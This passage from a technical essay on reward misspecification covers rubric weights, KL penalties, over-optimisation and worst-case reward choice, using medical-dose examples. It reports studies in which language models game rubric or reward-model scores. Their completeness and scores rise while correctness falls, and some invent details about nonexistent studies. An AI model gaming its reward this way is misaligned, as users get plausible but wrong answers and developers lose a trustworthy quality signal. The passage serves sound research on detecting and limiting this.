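| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.709 | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.679 | 5.8% |
| 1 (Z ignored) | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 16.8% |

Small errors in the weight lose little value here, but leaving out an outcome loses much more. This result depends partly on the shape of the curve. If the treatments lay on the straight line Y + Z = 1, any weight above 0.5 would select Y = 1, so using 0.7 or ignoring Z would lose nothing. But a weight of 0.49 would select Z = 1 and lose a third of the value.

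The lower limit of zero on Z also matters. Suppose we drop it and add a treatment with Y = 1.05 and Z = −3. An analyst who ignores Z will choose this treatment and get a true score of −0.57, while an analyst who uses a weight as wrong as 0.95 will still avoid it. But ignoring Z would be harmless if Z always rose with Y, as in the exercise example. Data from more patients will reduce the error in w, but it won't help with an outcome that nobody recorded.

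Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained a model on medical questions using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking correctness or avoiding faults. Three strong language models then judged the answers. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

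On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges were language models, and the experiment didn't test whether rebalancing the rubric would fix the problem. But the qualities that declined had little weight in the rubrics, as the curve example would predict.

### When order is enough

In best-of-n, a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This method picks the best answer as long as the scores rank the answers in the correct order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which every score is too high by the same constant, and best-of-n still picks the best answer.

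Choices between risky options also depend on the size of the gaps in value between results, as in the earlier example of a gamble on a result worth 1.5 or 10. Skalse and colleagues note that logistic comparisons reveal these gaps only because of the error formula. Choices between gambles, like those in Amin and Singh's experiments, reveal them without such a formula, but only if people judge gambles by their expected value.

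Training that balances reward against staying near the original model needs the gaps too. Developers usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the original to give the answers it now gives. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain, is

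new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / λ).

A reward model's scores are the true values multiplied by β, the annotators' choice precision, so the result of optimising them depends on β/λ, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the original system. Doubling β has the same effect as halving λ, and a developer who doesn't know β can't tell how much true value the system will give up to stay close to the original.

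Suppose the better of two answers is worth 1 more than the other and starts with a probability of 10%. With β = 1 and λ = 1, training raises that probability to 23%. If the developer instead keeps only labels on which three annotators agree, β triples and the same λ raises the probability to 69%, though nobody's values have changed. Developers can compare the results of several values of λ, but they need an independent measure of quality to do so. If annotators are four times as precise about code as about poetry, no single λ will be right for both.

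### Scores for unusual answers

Even a correctly identified weight may not be enough to score an unusual option. An analyst who knows that w is 0.6 must still extrapolate how a dose twice as high as any in the records would affect Y and Z. If the dose also causes kidney failure, which no recorded dose did, the analyst cannot infer the weight on avoiding it from past choices. A reward model is even less constrained, because its network can score ordinary answers correctly and still give almost any score to answers unlike them.

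*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The original model gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the rare answer has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Weakening the penalty then has these effects:

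| λ | Average score | Average quality | Share of the rare, bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

The score rises in every row, while quality rises and then falls sharply. Testing the reward model on the original model's answers would give little warning of this fall, because it correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers there.

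Zhang and colleagues show that mistakes about the best answers do the most harm. If we measure quality by an answer's percentile among the original model's answers, the average is 50 before training. By their formula with λ = 0.1, training on a correct score raises the average to 90. It stays at 90 if the score reverses the order of the worst half of answers, but falls to 60 if it reverses the best half. The formula applies only when equally good answers get equal scores, so it doesn't cover errors like the irrelevant feature.

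The best answers may also be the hardest to rank. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a rubric's preferences matched a judge's on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as wrong, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubric was worse than chance. Refining the rubrics by comparing strong answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to as much as 49.2%.

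### Experiments on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a score after this has stopped improving what the score is supposed to measure. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models and used two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. The training scores kept rising, but measured quality levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in measured quality.

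Two of the reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on new ones (79.8%), but training language models against them produced opposite faults. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, language models trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95% before training. Those trained against the other did so in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

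Wang and colleagues say the drift penalty is why quality levelled off instead of falling. In single runs with other settings, quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations when the penalty was five times weaker, and by at most 0.007 when it was stronger.

Quality has fallen much further in other experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that in medical training, quality on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. In science, quality fell by 22 percentage points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. The KL divergence was below 0.01 at each of the three checkpoints, so quality can fall even when the KL divergence is small.

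Best-of-n can fail in the same way, because a larger n makes the candidates more likely to include a rare answer with an undeserved high score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, and in its experiments true reward rises and then collapses. Developers can estimate where the peak is and stop there, but to do this they need true scores for a sample of answers.

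### Choosing for the worst reward that fits

When several rewards fit the data, most methods pick one and optimise it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. The loss under each reward is how far the option falls short of the best possible choice.

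Suppose the choices for types A and B have narrowed w to between 0.5 and 0.625. For a new type of patient, the higher dose lowers Y by 0.18 and raises Z by 0.22. It is better than the lower dose by 0.02 if w is 0.5 and worse by 0.03 if w is 0.625. Choosing the higher dose could lose at most 0.03, and choosing the lower dose at most 0.02, so the method selects the lower one. If the doctor can randomise, giving the higher dose 40% of the time limits the expected loss to 0.012.

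Skalse and colleagues would count these data as insufficient, because the weights that fit them disagree about the best dose. Lazzati and Metelli instead ask how much reward the disagreement could lose. In one of their examples, with one number filled in, option 1 is worth 1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second, while option 2 is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Always choosing option 1 can lose at most 0.1 compared with the better option. They suggest mixing the two equally, but that could lose 0.5. The best mix picks option 1 about 91% of the time and can lose at most 0.091.

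If the true reward is among those that fit, the loss can't exceed the calculated worst case. Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that any fitting reward allows and returns the midpoint. With high probability, the error is at most a margin ε plus half the width of that range, and the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/ε².

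In the demonstration, the rewards that fit the data allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary fitting reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

One objection is that the method can be too cautious. The range in the demonstration doesn't show which policy is better, and a far-fetched reward at one end affects the answer as much as a plausible one would. A Bayesian approach like Ramachandran and Amir's minimises the average loss instead, but it needs a prior probability for each reward. Lazzati and Metelli accept that when the worst-case loss is too high, the only options are to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

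Lazzati and Metelli's method isn't always cautious about unfamiliar options, however. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 0.4 and an unfamiliar one could be worth anything from 0 to 1. A rule that maximises the lowest possible value picks the familiar answer. But the familiar answer could fall short of the best choice by 0.6 and the unfamiliar one by only 0.4, so their rule picks the unfamiliar answer if it must pick one. Developers who want to avoid over-optimisation may therefore prefer to maximise the lowest possible value, though they would miss some unusual answers that are better.

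Neither rule helps if the true reward is missing from the set. For the doctor with a pull towards Z, fitting the logistic model to unlimited data leaves only w = 0.56 in the set, although the true weight is 0.7. Allowing for a possible pull would restore 0.7, but it would also admit many other weights and make the worst case worse.
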